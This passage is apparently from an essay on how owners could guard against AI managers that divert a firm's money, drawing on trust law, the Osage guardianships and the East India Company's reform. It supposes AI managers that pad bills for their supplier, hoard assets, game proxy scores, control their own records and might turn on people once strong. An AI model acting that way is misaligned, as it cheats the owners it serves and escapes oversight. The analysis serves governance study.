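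Paying the owner a share of revenue also has drawbacks. If higher fuel prices cut the year's profit to $300,000, the company would still owe $360,000 and would have to use its savings or borrow. The company might also turn away profitable jobs. A job that brought in $10,000 and cost $9,800 would add $200 to profit, but the company would owe the owner $360 on it, so a manager that wanted to keep cash in the company would refuse the job.

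Requiring a company to pay out a share of its assets works better against hoarding, because the payment rises with every dollar the company keeps in its own name. But if a valuer based the freight company's value on its reported profits, the padded bills would reduce the payment just as they do under a profit rule. Valuation is safer for land or listed shares, because the manager doesn't set their prices. The payment also takes a smaller share of the return as growth speeds up, since 5% of assets is half of a 10% return but only a sixth of a 30% return.

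None of these rules protects the money the company keeps. After the bank sent the owner her $360,000, the manager could still divert the rest of the profit. The owner could ask for a larger share, but if she took 12% of revenue, which is all the profit in a normal year, the company would run short in any worse year.

### When a payout leaves the owner better off

Whether the owner should want larger payouts depends on what she would do with the money. Suppose the manager diverts a fraction *e* of the earnings the company keeps and invests the rest at a yearly return of *r*. Each dollar kept then brings the owner

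(1 − *e*) × *r*

a year. If she plans to reinvest, a payout helps her only if she can earn more than that elsewhere.

If a company earns 10% and its manager diverts a sixth of that return, an owner gains by withdrawing her money only if she can earn more than 8.3% elsewhere. A 20% tax on dividends would raise that threshold to 10.4%, because she would have only 80 cents of each dollar to reinvest. If the company earned 30%, she would need more than 25% even without the tax. If she could earn only 10% elsewhere, she would do better to leave her money in the company unless the manager diverted more than two thirds of the return. Rapid growth therefore makes diversion more dangerous and withdrawal more expensive for owners.

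The owner may not find a better investment for the payout. If AI systems manage every other firm too, and each diverts the same fraction *e*, a reinvested dollar will earn her the same (1 − *e*) × *r* as before, less any tax. The payout then protects only what she spends and her power to leave.

Protecting the money an owner spends is worthwhile, because most people own shares so that they can spend the returns. But spending also lets diverted wealth catch up with the owners' wealth sooner.

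The power to leave matters most when the manager is expensive to replace. The freight company would need $3 million to get through a change of managers, and the present manager might control all its cash. The owner could save that much herself by setting aside payouts of $360,000 a year for a little over eight years, even without interest.

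## Fiduciary duty and trust law applied to AI managers

Payouts protect only the money that leaves the company. The manager still controls the rest, much as a trustee holds and manages property for a beneficiary. The beneficiary is often a child or someone the giver did not trust with money, who can't supervise the trustee or judge the results. English judges responded by imposing fiduciary duties, which legally require trustees to act loyally and take no unauthorised profit.

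### Profits a trustee may not keep

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market at Romford for a child and asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit. The landlord refused because a child could not bind himself to the terms, and the trustee took the new lease for himself. Judy Legal's *Keech v Sanford* mentions "clear proof" of the refusal, so the child seems to have lost nothing he could have had.

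The Lord Chancellor still ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and the profits he had made from it. In Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, he reasons, without accusing the trustee of fraud, that landlords would renew few leases for beneficiaries if trustees could take the leases themselves after such a refusal. A dishonest trustee could obtain a refusal by asking half-heartedly or by secretly offering a higher rent. Years later, a child could easily prove who held the lease but could hardly prove how the trustee had obtained the refusal.

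*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) applied the ban to two men who had made the beneficiaries richer. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a badly run textile company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, bought nearly all the rest with their own money and reorganised the business. The trustees had no power to buy those shares, and one of them had also rejected the idea, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment (*Phipps v Boardman*, vLex). The two men made about £75,000, and the trust's own shares gained about £47,000.

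Another beneficiary sued, and in *Phipps v Boardman* the House of Lords decided by three to two that the men had to give up their profit because they had learned of the opportunity while acting for the trust. They were allowed to keep generous pay for their work. Lord Upjohn dissented. He accepted the general rule against such profits, which he described as part of a wider ban on letting duty and interest conflict, but he saw no realistic possibility of a conflict in this case.

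Many lawyers have found the decision harsh. In 2025 a group of businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to depart from it, after a court had ordered them to surrender about $134 million. They argued that fiduciaries should be allowed to keep any profit they would have made without breaking their duty. All seven justices refused. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, based the duty to account for profits on the single-minded loyalty that fiduciaries undertake.

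### What the owner has to prove

Suppose the freight company's AI manager gives 100 contracts to a business that the AI's supplier owns. Eighty are fairly priced, and the other 20 are padded by $10,000 each. The owner could recover her $200,000 by proving harm, but she would have to identify the padded contracts and show what each job should have cost. If the supplier were a fiduciary, she would need to prove only that it owned the business and that she had not agreed to the arrangement. She could then claim the supplier's profit on all 100 contracts.

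She also would not have to prove what the AI manager intended. This matters because nobody may know whether it inflated the bills by mistake or to benefit its supplier.

A flat ban can also prevent good deals, because some of the 80 fair contracts may have been the cheapest available. The owner can permit such deals in advance if the fiduciary tells her everything relevant. The legal scholar John Langbein argued in 2005 that a trustee should also be able to defend a deal by proving that it served the beneficiary. He reasoned that judges once had poor means of establishing the facts, but that modern records and court procedures have largely solved that problem.

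An AI manager would write its own logs, and might also supply the only expert explanation of why the price was fair. Even complete logs may therefore not strengthen Langbein's argument. Unless the owner has reliable evidence from another source, she is in much the same position as the child in 1726.

### Trust law as a reply to agency costs

Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, treats fiduciary duties as a way to limit what owners lose by delegating. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains why other methods fall short. Experts are hard to instruct and monitor, and pay gives them only a limited incentive to act in the owner's interest. For example, an estate agent on a 5% commission will not put in $100 worth of effort to raise a house's price by $1,000, because the agent would earn only $50 more.

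Fiduciary law leaves the expert free to act but lets the beneficiary ask a court to review the decision afterwards. Narrower duties make that review easier. Trustees must keep adequate records, label the trust's property and keep it separate from their own. A trustee who mixes trust property with their own has broken a rule, so the beneficiary need not prove disloyalty.

The duty to surrender profits removes an incentive to take secret commissions that damages alone would leave in place. Suppose a fuel company pays a $200,000 commission to the supplier of an owner's AI manager, and the owner can prove a loss of only $50,000. If the supplier owed her only damages, it would keep $150,000. It would do better to tell her about the offer and ask for a share if it had to give her the whole commission. Sitkoff therefore sees the rule as a way to get the better-informed party to disclose what it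 knows.

The rule deters only those who expect to be caught. Let *G* be the secret gain and *q* the chance that the owner discovers it. Cheating stops paying when the sum the wrongdoer must hand over on discovery is at least

*G* / *q*.

If a supplier gained $200,000 and had a one in four chance of being discovered, it would have to face a bill of $800,000 to cancel out the gain on average. If it only had to surrender the gain, it would still be $150,000 better off on average. Sitkoff acknowledges the problem of fiduciaries hiding profits, and notes that modern courts can add punitive damages. Cheap AI auditors could also help. If they raised the chance of discovery to four in five, a bill of $250,000 would be enough.

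Beneficiaries can also trace property that a trustee has wrongly given away, and claim whatever the recipient exchanged it for. They cannot take it from someone who paid for it in good faith without knowing of the breach. Sitkoff justifies this by arguing that the recipient can usually detect the breach more easily than the beneficiary can.

Tracing is especially valuable when capital grows fast, because it lets an owner claim the investments made with the money, at their present value, instead of only the original sum.

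These remedies work best for owners with large stakes. A trust usually has only a few beneficiaries, each with enough at stake to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A typical shareholder in a public company has too little at stake, so Sitkoff considers the lawyers the real party in interest in many shareholder suits. The freight company's owner would have a strong reason to sue, but someone with $50 of shares in each of a thousand AI-managed firms would not.

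Tritt, in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, objects that Sitkoff's approach puts economic principles ahead of the wishes of the person who set up the trust. This objection is serious for family trusts, whose founders often care about more than wealth, but less so for an owner who mainly wants her company's income.

### Guardians and trustees who served others

The Osage Nation in Oklahoma owned the oil under its reservation, and the 2,229 people on the tribal roll each received an equal share of the income, called a headright. By 1923 the oil was bringing in more than $30 million a year. The federal government treated many Osage adults as incompetent to manage money, largely because of how much Native ancestry they had. County courts appointed guardians for them, usually local white businessmen and lawyers.

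The guardians owed their wards a duty of loyalty and answered to the courts. Many nevertheless sold their wards goods from their own shops at inflated prices or took kickbacks from other merchants. Judges often gave guardianships to political supporters and so had little reason to examine the accounts closely. David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) cites a government estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. Some people also murdered Osage to inherit their headrights. The official count was at least 24 deaths, and Grann thinks there were many more.

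Trust law already banned everything these guardians did with their wards' money. But the bans did not help a ward when the judge who would hear the complaint had chosen the guardian, and the guardian controlled the money the ward needed to hire a lawyer.

In another case, the federal government was the trustee. From 1887 it divided many reservations into individual plots, held them in trust and leased them to ranchers, loggers and oil companies. It was supposed to collect the rent and pay it to the owners. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Tribe, sued on behalf of about 300,000 account holders, asking the government to show what had happened to their money.

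The government could not account for the money because officials had lost or destroyed many of the records. Treasury staff destroyed another 162 boxes of documents while the lawsuit was under way. A judge ruled in 1999 that the government had broken its duties, but nine years later another judge concluded that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend. He awarded the account holders $455.6 million, and an appeals court set the award aside.

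The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, while the account holders had claimed as much as $47 billion. More than half of the settlement was for buying small shares of land, so people could receive that money only by selling their shares. Cobell died in 2011, before the first payments went out.

An AI manager could keep far better records than the government's clerks did, but if it held the only copy, it could defeat the duty to account just as thoroughly.

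### Which remedies need a human

Some of trust law's remedies work only on people, but others depend on where the money went.

| Remedy | What it depends on | Use against an AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Shame and prison | A person who fears disgrace or confinement | None, though people behind the AI may fear them |
| Damages | A wrongdoer with property of its own | Possible against a supplier, but not against an AI that owns nothing |
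| Surrender of profits | A gain that someone has made | Possible if a supplier profited, but not if the AI gained only a higher proxy score |
| Tracing | Property that still exists in some form | Possible for cash, chips or shares, but not for computing the manager has used up |
| Separation of assets | A bank or registry that the manager does not control | As useful as against a human |
| Duty to account | Records that the manager cannot falsify | Easier than with a human if others hold copies |

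How much the owner could recover therefore depends on why the manager diverted the money. If it spent $200,000 on inflated contracts with its supplier's affiliates, she could pursue the affiliates for the money. If it prepaid for computing, she could try to claim the unused part. But if it spent the money on night drivers to raise its punctuality score, the drivers could keep their wages because they did honest work for them. Trust law deals best with stewards who enrich someone, which an AI pursuing the wrong measure may not do.

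### Who owes the duty now

Current law usually places fiduciary duties on people. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons. But the board can let an AI system make nearly all the decisions. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the choice to adopt AI as part of the board's strategic role, which directors must carry out in the company's best interests. It describes this duty as flexible enough to cover AI, but rarely enforced.

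Delaware's courts also generally hold directors liable for poor supervision only if they acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring warnings or making no attempt to set up a reporting system. A director who received weekly reports from the AI manager and understood none of them might well escape liability. If the freight company's owner appointed herself as the only director, she would have no other director to sue.

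Suing the AI manager would not work either. American agency law, as Kolt quotes it, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and an AI system is not a legal person. Kolt therefore uses agency law mainly as a source of principles for designing and regulating AI agents.

The owner might have a better claim against the supplier. Courts sometimes impose fiduciary duties on people who would not normally have them. Sitkoff gives the example of *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), in which an American court imposed them on an investment adviser who had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, and whose client could not monitor how he used his expertise. A company that sells an AI manager to people who know nothing about freight could be in a similar position.

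The supplier would probably reply that its licence ruled out any such duty. Sitkoff explains that people can vary most fiduciary duties by agreement, but a trustee cannot escape liability for acting in bad faith. This protection is weaker in companies than in ordinary trusts. The owner might therefore put her shares into a trust and pay a professional trustee to hire the AI manager. She could then sue someone able to pay damages, although the trustee would charge for that risk and might understand the AI no better than she did.

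Arbel and colleagues point out that Wyoming and Tennessee have laws for "decentralized autonomous organizations", firms whose members can leave governance to an algorithm. Rules about human directors may therefore matter less if AI-managed firms can choose another legal form.

### AI that follows the law

If the law cannot punish an AI manager, developers might build one that obeys the law without the threat of punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to design agents that rigorously comply. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law, unlike what the paper calls "AI henchmen", which would break the law on their principals' behalf.

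Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few fixed rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read laws in ordinary language, look up changes and consult lawyers about hard cases. They want to add to the liability of the people who make and use AI, not replace it. They are especially concerned about government work, where officials are often immune from lawsuits.

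A law-following manager of the freight company would refuse to falsify the accounts or help a controlling shareholder rob the others. It would also refuse to send invoices to strangers for work it had not done, as Alibaba's model did in the Bottleneck Labs trial. In both cases it would protect other people from the owner's side as well as protecting the owner.

It would protect her less well against diversion that breaks no clear rule. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Criminal law covers embezzlement and fraud, but rarely a manager that buys three more lorries than the business needs. To prevent that, the agent would also need a duty of loyalty, and would have to apply it to its own reasons for buying the lorries. Developers would have to instil this duty by training, and the agent could instead learn a proxy for loyalty, such as producing paperwork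 that a judge would accept.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers of an A-corp to obey the law, even if they don't care about it, because a court could otherwise take away the firm's resources.

Identified people would own each A-corp, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on a public register. The register would also hold the digital keys that prove who may act for the firm. An AI manager with the main key could issue limited permissions to other AI systems. For example, it could let one agent buy fuel for up to $10,000 until the end of March, and let another read invoices but not spend money. A bank or supplier would check the permission automatically and reject anything outside it.

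Every action would leave a signed record, so investigators could trace a payment back through each permission to the main key and then to the human owner. The owner could normally lose no more than her stake, as in an ordinary company, but courts could make her pay more if, for example, she had given the firm too little capital or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for public-facing actions, and require businesses to check their credentials.

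This would help the freight company's owner trace diverted money, but it might also make the money harder to recover. Under the proposal, anything signed with a valid key counts as the firm's own act, so a company that received an inflated payment could say that it had checked the signature and dealt in good faith. According to Sitkoff, the more freely trustees can deal with outsiders, the more beneficiaries must depend on controls inside the trust.

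### Why AI managers would guard the assets

Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to set up many of those controls themselves, because they could not pursue their goals if they lost the firm's assets.

In one thought experiment, a copy of Claude controls an A-corp and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, with instructions to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access to the firm's money. The first copy cannot be sure that the second shares its goal, so it might allow the second copy only to research taxis to the airport. It could trust the second copy more as it proved reliable. Managers that were careless with access would let other AI systems spend their firms' money, and those firms would eventually fail.

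They use the same reasoning to respond to the fear that an AI manager might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on people. A manager with a lawful way to build up resources would have more to lose by rebelling, and other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have reason to help stop it.

They answer critics who think A-corps would hasten human disempowerment by asking, "Compared to what?" Without A-corps, the returns from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Taxes might discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, who can choose leisure instead of work. Voters could also keep AI out of critical industries, or let A-corps grow only if they had a record of trustworthiness.

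This reply shows that A-corps could be compatible with a fair distribution of wealth, but it relies on governments to bring one about. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their wealth to influence governments, which might weaken the power to tax when people most need it. The reply also concerns people in general, whereas an owner whose AI manager kept her returns would still have lost them, even if she got a little back through a public benefit.

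### Guarding the assets for whom

A manager that guards the firm's money for its own purposes is not loyal as trust law requires. It would stop a subordinate from stealing $50,000, and the owner would benefit. But a $50,000 dividend would reduce the manager's resources just as much as the theft, so the manager would have the same reason to prevent both.

Arbel and colleagues recognise the conflict in a footnote. They think an owner might allow her AI manager a salary, and they suggest that she could also take all the firm's assets as dividends and close it. The threat of closure gives the owner some bargaining power, but not much if the firm is worth far more running than closed.

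The freight company could distribute $1.2 million a year, but its lorries and depots would sell for only $2 million, which would earn the owner $200,000 a year at 10%. If her only remedy were to close the company, the manager could keep almost $1 million a year for its own goals and she would still be better off leaving the company open. If she could replace the manager, at a cost equivalent to $300,000 a year, the manager would have to pay her at least $900,000 a year.

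An agreed salary would be more acceptable under trust law, which lets a beneficiary consent to a conflict of interest. But Sitkoff notes that the fiduciary must first disclose the important facts and must still deal fairly. If the owner relied on the manager to tell her how much the company could afford to pay her, her consent would mean little. A Delaware court held in *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002) that a trust without binding obligations is a trust in name only, and closer to an outright gift. An A-corp whose manager could spend the assets as it liked would be close to such a trust.

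Such a manager could still serve the owner well if its post were valuable enough and she could check what it owed her, as was the case with the East India Company's servants before 1757. She would also need her own key that overrode the manager's, so that the bank would follow her instructions if she dismissed the manager.

With that key, she could turn some of trust law's bans into limits that the bank enforced. The bank could refuse any payment to the supplier's known affiliates, and any payment above $10,000 without her approval. These limits would be harder for the manager to break than the covenants were for the Company's servants, but it could still split large payments or use unlisted affiliates. Tighter limits would also stop it from seizing good opportunities. If a rival offered ten lorries at half price for one afternoon, the manager would have to wait for approval from an owner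 who could not tell whether the offer was a bargain.

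## Parliament's takeover of the East India Company and the need for an outside enforcer

Owners depend on a bank to honour their key and on a court to enforce a ban on secret profits. The East India Company's directors could forbid their servants in Bengal to take presents, but they had nobody there to enforce the ban. Parliament eventually provided the enforcement. It began by restricting the shareholders' dividend, and gained real control only in the 1780s, nearly thirty years after Plassey.

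### Claiming a share of the revenues

In November 1766 the House of Commons resolved to inquire into the East India Company's affairs. The Company had held the revenues of Bengal for just over a year, and ministers wanted them. Ahmad (2005) writes in *The British Enlightenment and Ideas of Empire in India 1756-1773* that the government tried to assert a right to the revenues in 1767 but failed, and that the question of who owned them stayed open for years.

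The government settled for part of the money. Under the terms Courtenay Ilbert sets out in *The Government of India*, the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year for two years and could keep its territory in the meantime. Parliament also capped the dividend at 10%, overruling the shareholders' vote for 12½%. It took the vote away from anyone who had held stock for less than six months, to stop people from buying stock just to swing an election, as Clive and his friends had done.

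None of this affected the men taking presents in Bengal, but it gave the state a reason to care about them. Under a second agreement, in 1769, the Treasury's £400,000 would shrink if the dividend fell below 10%, so the Treasury would lose money if these men ruined the Company.

### The loan and the Regulating Act

In July 1772 the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay over the next three months. In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million at 4% and suspended its yearly £400,000 payment to the government until it repaid the loan. In return, Parliament imposed conditions like those a bank might set. It capped the dividend at 6% until the Company repaid the loan, and then at 7% until the Company cut its bond debt to £1.5 million. The directors had to show the Treasury their accounts every six months and could accept no more than £300,000 a year of bills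 from India, less than a third of what the Bengal council had issued for the 1770 season. The Company repaid the loan in 1777 (Bogart 2017, *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*).

Parliament dealt with the Company's servants in a separate law, the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act named Warren Hastings governor-general of Bengal and named four councillors to govern with him. It paid the governor-general £25,000 a year and each councillor £10,000, and barred all five from trading or accepting presents. At that salary, Hastings would have needed more than nine years to earn what Mir Jafar gave Clive in 1757. The Act also provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta, whose judges the king appointed.

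The Act worked badly because it divided power without saying clearly how much each party had. Hastings had one vote in five, and three councillors who had come from England outvoted him for nearly two years. Parliament had not settled which Indians the Supreme Court could try, or by what law. When the court sent its sheriff to seize a landholder's property at Cossijurah, the council sent soldiers to drive the sheriff off. The judges had the king's authority but no troops, and in 1781 Parliament changed the law largely in the council's favour.

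The Act also failed to make the shareholders more vigilant. It doubled the stock they needed for a vote, to £1,000. Adam Smith thought many of them cared more about patronage than dividends, and he argued in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* that they might still side with Company servants who had defied them. The Commons had also resolved that the state should eventually take three quarters of any surplus left after an 8% dividend. Smith thought people who had managed badly when the whole surplus was theirs would hardly manage better for a quarter of it. In 1782 the Commons called for Hastings's recall, and the shareholders overruled the directors to keep him.

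Men who had already brought their fortunes home generally kept them. According to Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*, John Burgoyne, who chaired a Commons committee on the Company, accused its officials of abusing their power, but other members defended them and they went unpunished.

### The Board of Control and the trial of Hastings

In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand the Company's powers to seven commissioners named in his bill. They would also have controlled appointments in India, and opponents said Fox wanted the jobs for his own party. The king, with the help of Company directors and shareholders, got the House of Lords to reject the bill and then dismissed the government.

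William Pitt's India Act of 1784 left appointments with the directors but gave the state final authority over policy. A Board of Control, which included the Chancellor of the Exchequer and a secretary of state, could read all the Company's papers and rewrite its orders on government, war and revenue. It could also send secret orders through a committee of at most three directors, without telling the others. The Act greatly weakened the shareholders by ending their power to overturn directors' decisions that the Board had approved, as Philips (1940) explains in *The East India Company 1784-1834*.

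Parliament was less successful at punishing individuals. The Act of 1784 made it extortion to accept a present and required returning servants to declare on oath how much property they had brought home. Parliament repealed the declaration requirement two years later. The Act also created a special court to try offences committed in India, but it seems never to have sat.

The Commons impeached Hastings instead, on charges of corruption and oppression. The Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him on every charge. His defence cost him about £70,000, and the Company gave him an annuity of £4,000. After the acquittal, the risk of conviction can't have frightened other Company servants much, although the prospect of seven years of expense and bad publicity might have. In *The Removal of Indian Civil Servants from the East India Company*, Moeller (2023) credits the impeachment with making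 corruption in India a leading subject of public debate in Britain.

### Cornwallis's bargain

Lord Cornwallis became governor-general in 1786. Unlike Hastings, he could overrule his council and commanded the army. He reported that the Company's representative at Benares had a salary of 1,000 rupees a month, or about £1,200 a year, but was making around £40,000.

Cornwallis made the Company's servants choose between two branches, according to History Home's *British India*. Those in the commercial branch could still trade on their own account, while those in the political branch had to give up trade in return for a large salary. A collector of revenue now received 1,500 rupees a month, about £1,800 a year, plus a commission on what he collected. In 1793 Parliament also tied pay to length of service, requiring three years in India for a post worth more than £500 a year and twelve for one worth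 more than £4,000.

This restored the loyalty condition that the conquest had broken. The salary made a post worth keeping again. For a collector with ten years left to serve and a 7% yearly risk of death, £1,800 a year is worth about £12,300, almost exactly what private trade had been worth to a mid-career servant before Plassey. Punishment also became more likely, because the governor-general was in Calcutta and did not have to wait a year for a reply from London. Cornwallis suspended the entire Board of Revenue for irregularities.

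The salary worked only because there was also less to take. No collector's pay could have matched the presents Clive received for installing a new ruler in Bengal, but by the 1780s the Company governed Bengal itself, and its officials could no longer be paid to put someone on the throne. In 1793 Cornwallis permanently fixed the revenue each landholder owed and let the landholder keep anything above it. After that, a collector could no longer earn much by taking bribes to set the sum too low.

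Indians bore much of the burden of reform. Cornwallis dismissed the senior Indian officials and reserved posts worth more than £500 a year for Europeans. Moeller finds that the Company's letters discussed corruption among Europeans far more than corruption among Indians, so Indian corruption does not explain these measures well.

The evidence that private fortunes shrank is mostly indirect. No later governor-general took presents on anything like Clive's scale, and the reforms closed off several of the largest sources of money. But smaller thefts continued, and Choi (2016), in *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858*, describes cases of embezzlement and fraud from the decades after the reforms. The Company sometimes spent more on pursuing an offender than it could expect to recover. In 1843, when a merchant captain reported that local people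 had robbed his stranded ship, the Company spent a year investigating whether he had robbed it himself. Such persistence should deter theft, but records of investigations cannot show how much theft went unnoticed.

### A guaranteed dividend

The shareholders benefited financially from losing control of the Company. Their dividend rose from 8% in 1784 to 10% under the Act of 1793 and 10½% under the Act of 1813, although that Act also ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India.

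Twenty years later the government wanted the Company to give up its monopoly in China and all its other trade. Charles Grant, the president of the Board of Control, offered the shareholders 10½% a year, charged on the revenues of India. When the directors questioned his other terms, he threatened to govern India without the Company. The shareholders asked for a guarantee fund of £3 million instead of £2 million but did not get it. Philips portrays them as half asleep and interested only in their dividend. A few objected that the people of India should not have to pay the dividend, but they lost the vote.

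Under the Act of 1833, the Company governed India as a trustee for the Crown, as The Victorian Web puts it. Shareholders received £630,000 a year on their £6 million of stock. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a great rebellion, but the payments continued until 1874, when the state bought the shareholders out at £200 for every £100 of stock. The law that arranged the buyout also dissolved the Company, according to MDWiki's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*. Someone who held £100 of stock for the forty years before the buyout would have received £420 in dividends, then £200 for the stock.

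The shareholders had averaged 8.2% in the half century before Plassey, when their income still depended on ships, cargoes and honest employees. By the end they received more than that, and their income no longer depended on trade. They had exchanged a residual claim on profits for a fixed payment owed by the state, which could raise the money by taxing people who had no vote.

### Why Parliament acted

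Parliament intervened because it wanted revenue and needed the Company's help to defend India against the French, not out of sympathy for absentee owners. It could make the Company obey because the monopoly expired unless Parliament renewed it, and because most Company servants who survived India eventually came home, where Parliament could question them.

Many members also had a personal interest in the Company. Bogart reports that 57 members of the Commons, about one in ten, had ties to it in May 1784, and 101 did by 1805. They had reason to want the Company to survive, but not always to want it reformed. Milestone Documents attributes part of Lord North's caution in 1773 to members with large stakes in the Company.

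In return for the rescue, the shareholders gave up control and part of the gains. In 1781 Parliament passed a law that gave three quarters of the surplus to the state and one quarter to the shareholders. On those terms, if the state recovered the $200,000 that the freight company's manager diverts each year, the owner would receive $50,000.

Parliament was also slow to intervene. It set up the Board of Control 27 years after Plassey, and in that time a diverted $200,000 growing at 30% a year would become about $240 million.

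### Who could do this for the owners of AI-managed firms

A tax authority perhaps has the best reason to act. At the American federal rate of 21%, $200,000 of padded bills lowers the freight company's tax by $42,000 a year. If 100,000 firms lost as much, the government would lose $4.2 billion a year, enough to pay for many investigators. But the government would lose nothing if the AI's supplier received the money and paid tax on it at the same rate. The tax authority would therefore have the most reason to pursue money that went abroad, or that the manager spent on computing for its own use and deducted as a cost.

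Legislators' own investments might not give them a reason to protect the owners of AI-managed firms. A member of Parliament with East India stock lost money if the Company failed, but a legislator with shares in an AI supplier could gain when the supplier pads its bills to those firms.

Governments have the power to act as an outside enforcer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But withdrawing a model is a blunt way to protect an owner. Parliament could discipline the Company's servants without shutting down its trade, whereas if the government withdrew the model that ran the freight company, the owner might have to pay $3 million to switch to another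 manager.

### What present measures protect

The newest American measure applies to the companies that develop AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in September. An auditor who checks a developer's safety controls has no duty to the owner of a freight company and would not normally see the company's fuel bills.

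The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The law's strictest duties concern "systemic" risks, such as serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's code of practice for providers lists loss of human control among these risks. A model that hoarded resources in thousands of firms might count as a systemic risk, but one firm's missing $200,000 would not.

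An investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission comes closer to protecting owners, because the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a supplier advertised an AI manager as loyal while knowing that it favoured the supplier's own services, the supplier might have deceived the owner as a customer. So far, though, the agency has asked Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

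The public rules that do protect owners' returns are older and do not concern AI. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have outsiders audit their accounts, and their managers must report on the controls behind those accounts. These rules would still apply if an AI system ran a listed company. They would not cover the freight company, because it is privately owned. Also, an auditor who confirms that a company paid a bill might not ask whether the price was fair.

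### Degrees of control over capital

People who own little or nothing would depend on the state even more than the freight company's owner does. Trammell and Ho rank ways to share out the wealth by how much control each would give people over capital, from least to most, setting aside how the state would raise the money.

| Arrangement | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
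| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | They vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state can also vote as a shareholder, wherever a firm moves |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote the shares and collect the dividends themselves |
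| Basic capital with off switches | Equipment of their own | They can redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it |

The order is not strict. A democratic state that voted a large block of shares might influence firms more than millions of small shareholders could. The voting power of personal shares also depends on the rules attached to them, and some carry no votes.

Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might not just hand out cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership could also protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, so each person's shares would benefit their neighbours too. A single large fund might also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, especially if private firms accepted only large investors.

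Those who argue for more control fear that states will abandon people whose work they no longer need. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed workers who could read and lived close together in cities, which also made it easier for them to organise strikes. If machines did all the work, people could no longer put pressure on employers or the state by striking.

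Trammell and Ho answer this fear by pointing out that rich countries already support the elderly. They also explain how such support could last even if only the rich had power. A rich man who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system that other taxpayers pay for, and they keep paying partly because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. The rich could make one another keep supporting everyone else in the same way. But Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the rich could upset this arrangement, and they understand why people might want a firmer guarantee.

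The example of the elderly is weaker than it looks because old people vote, many paid into their pensions for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Some of these ties would be missing between the owners of machines and people who had never worked.

The Company's shareholders are a better example for Trammell and Ho in one respect, because the state kept paying them for forty years after it stopped needing them. But the Mughal emperor was also promised a fixed yearly payment from Bengal's revenues, and the Company stopped paying him as soon as it had an excuse. Unlike the emperor, the shareholders had friends in Parliament, which guaranteed their money. A transfer from the state may therefore be fairly safe for people who still have a say in what the state does, but much less safe for anyone else.

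An off switch would help even people with no such friends, but mainly against a threat to cut them off altogether. Trammell and Ho admit that fitting important equipment with a means of destroying it would be extremely risky if done badly. A switch would help the freight company's owner little more than the threat to close the firm, because using it would cost her far more than ordinary diversion does.
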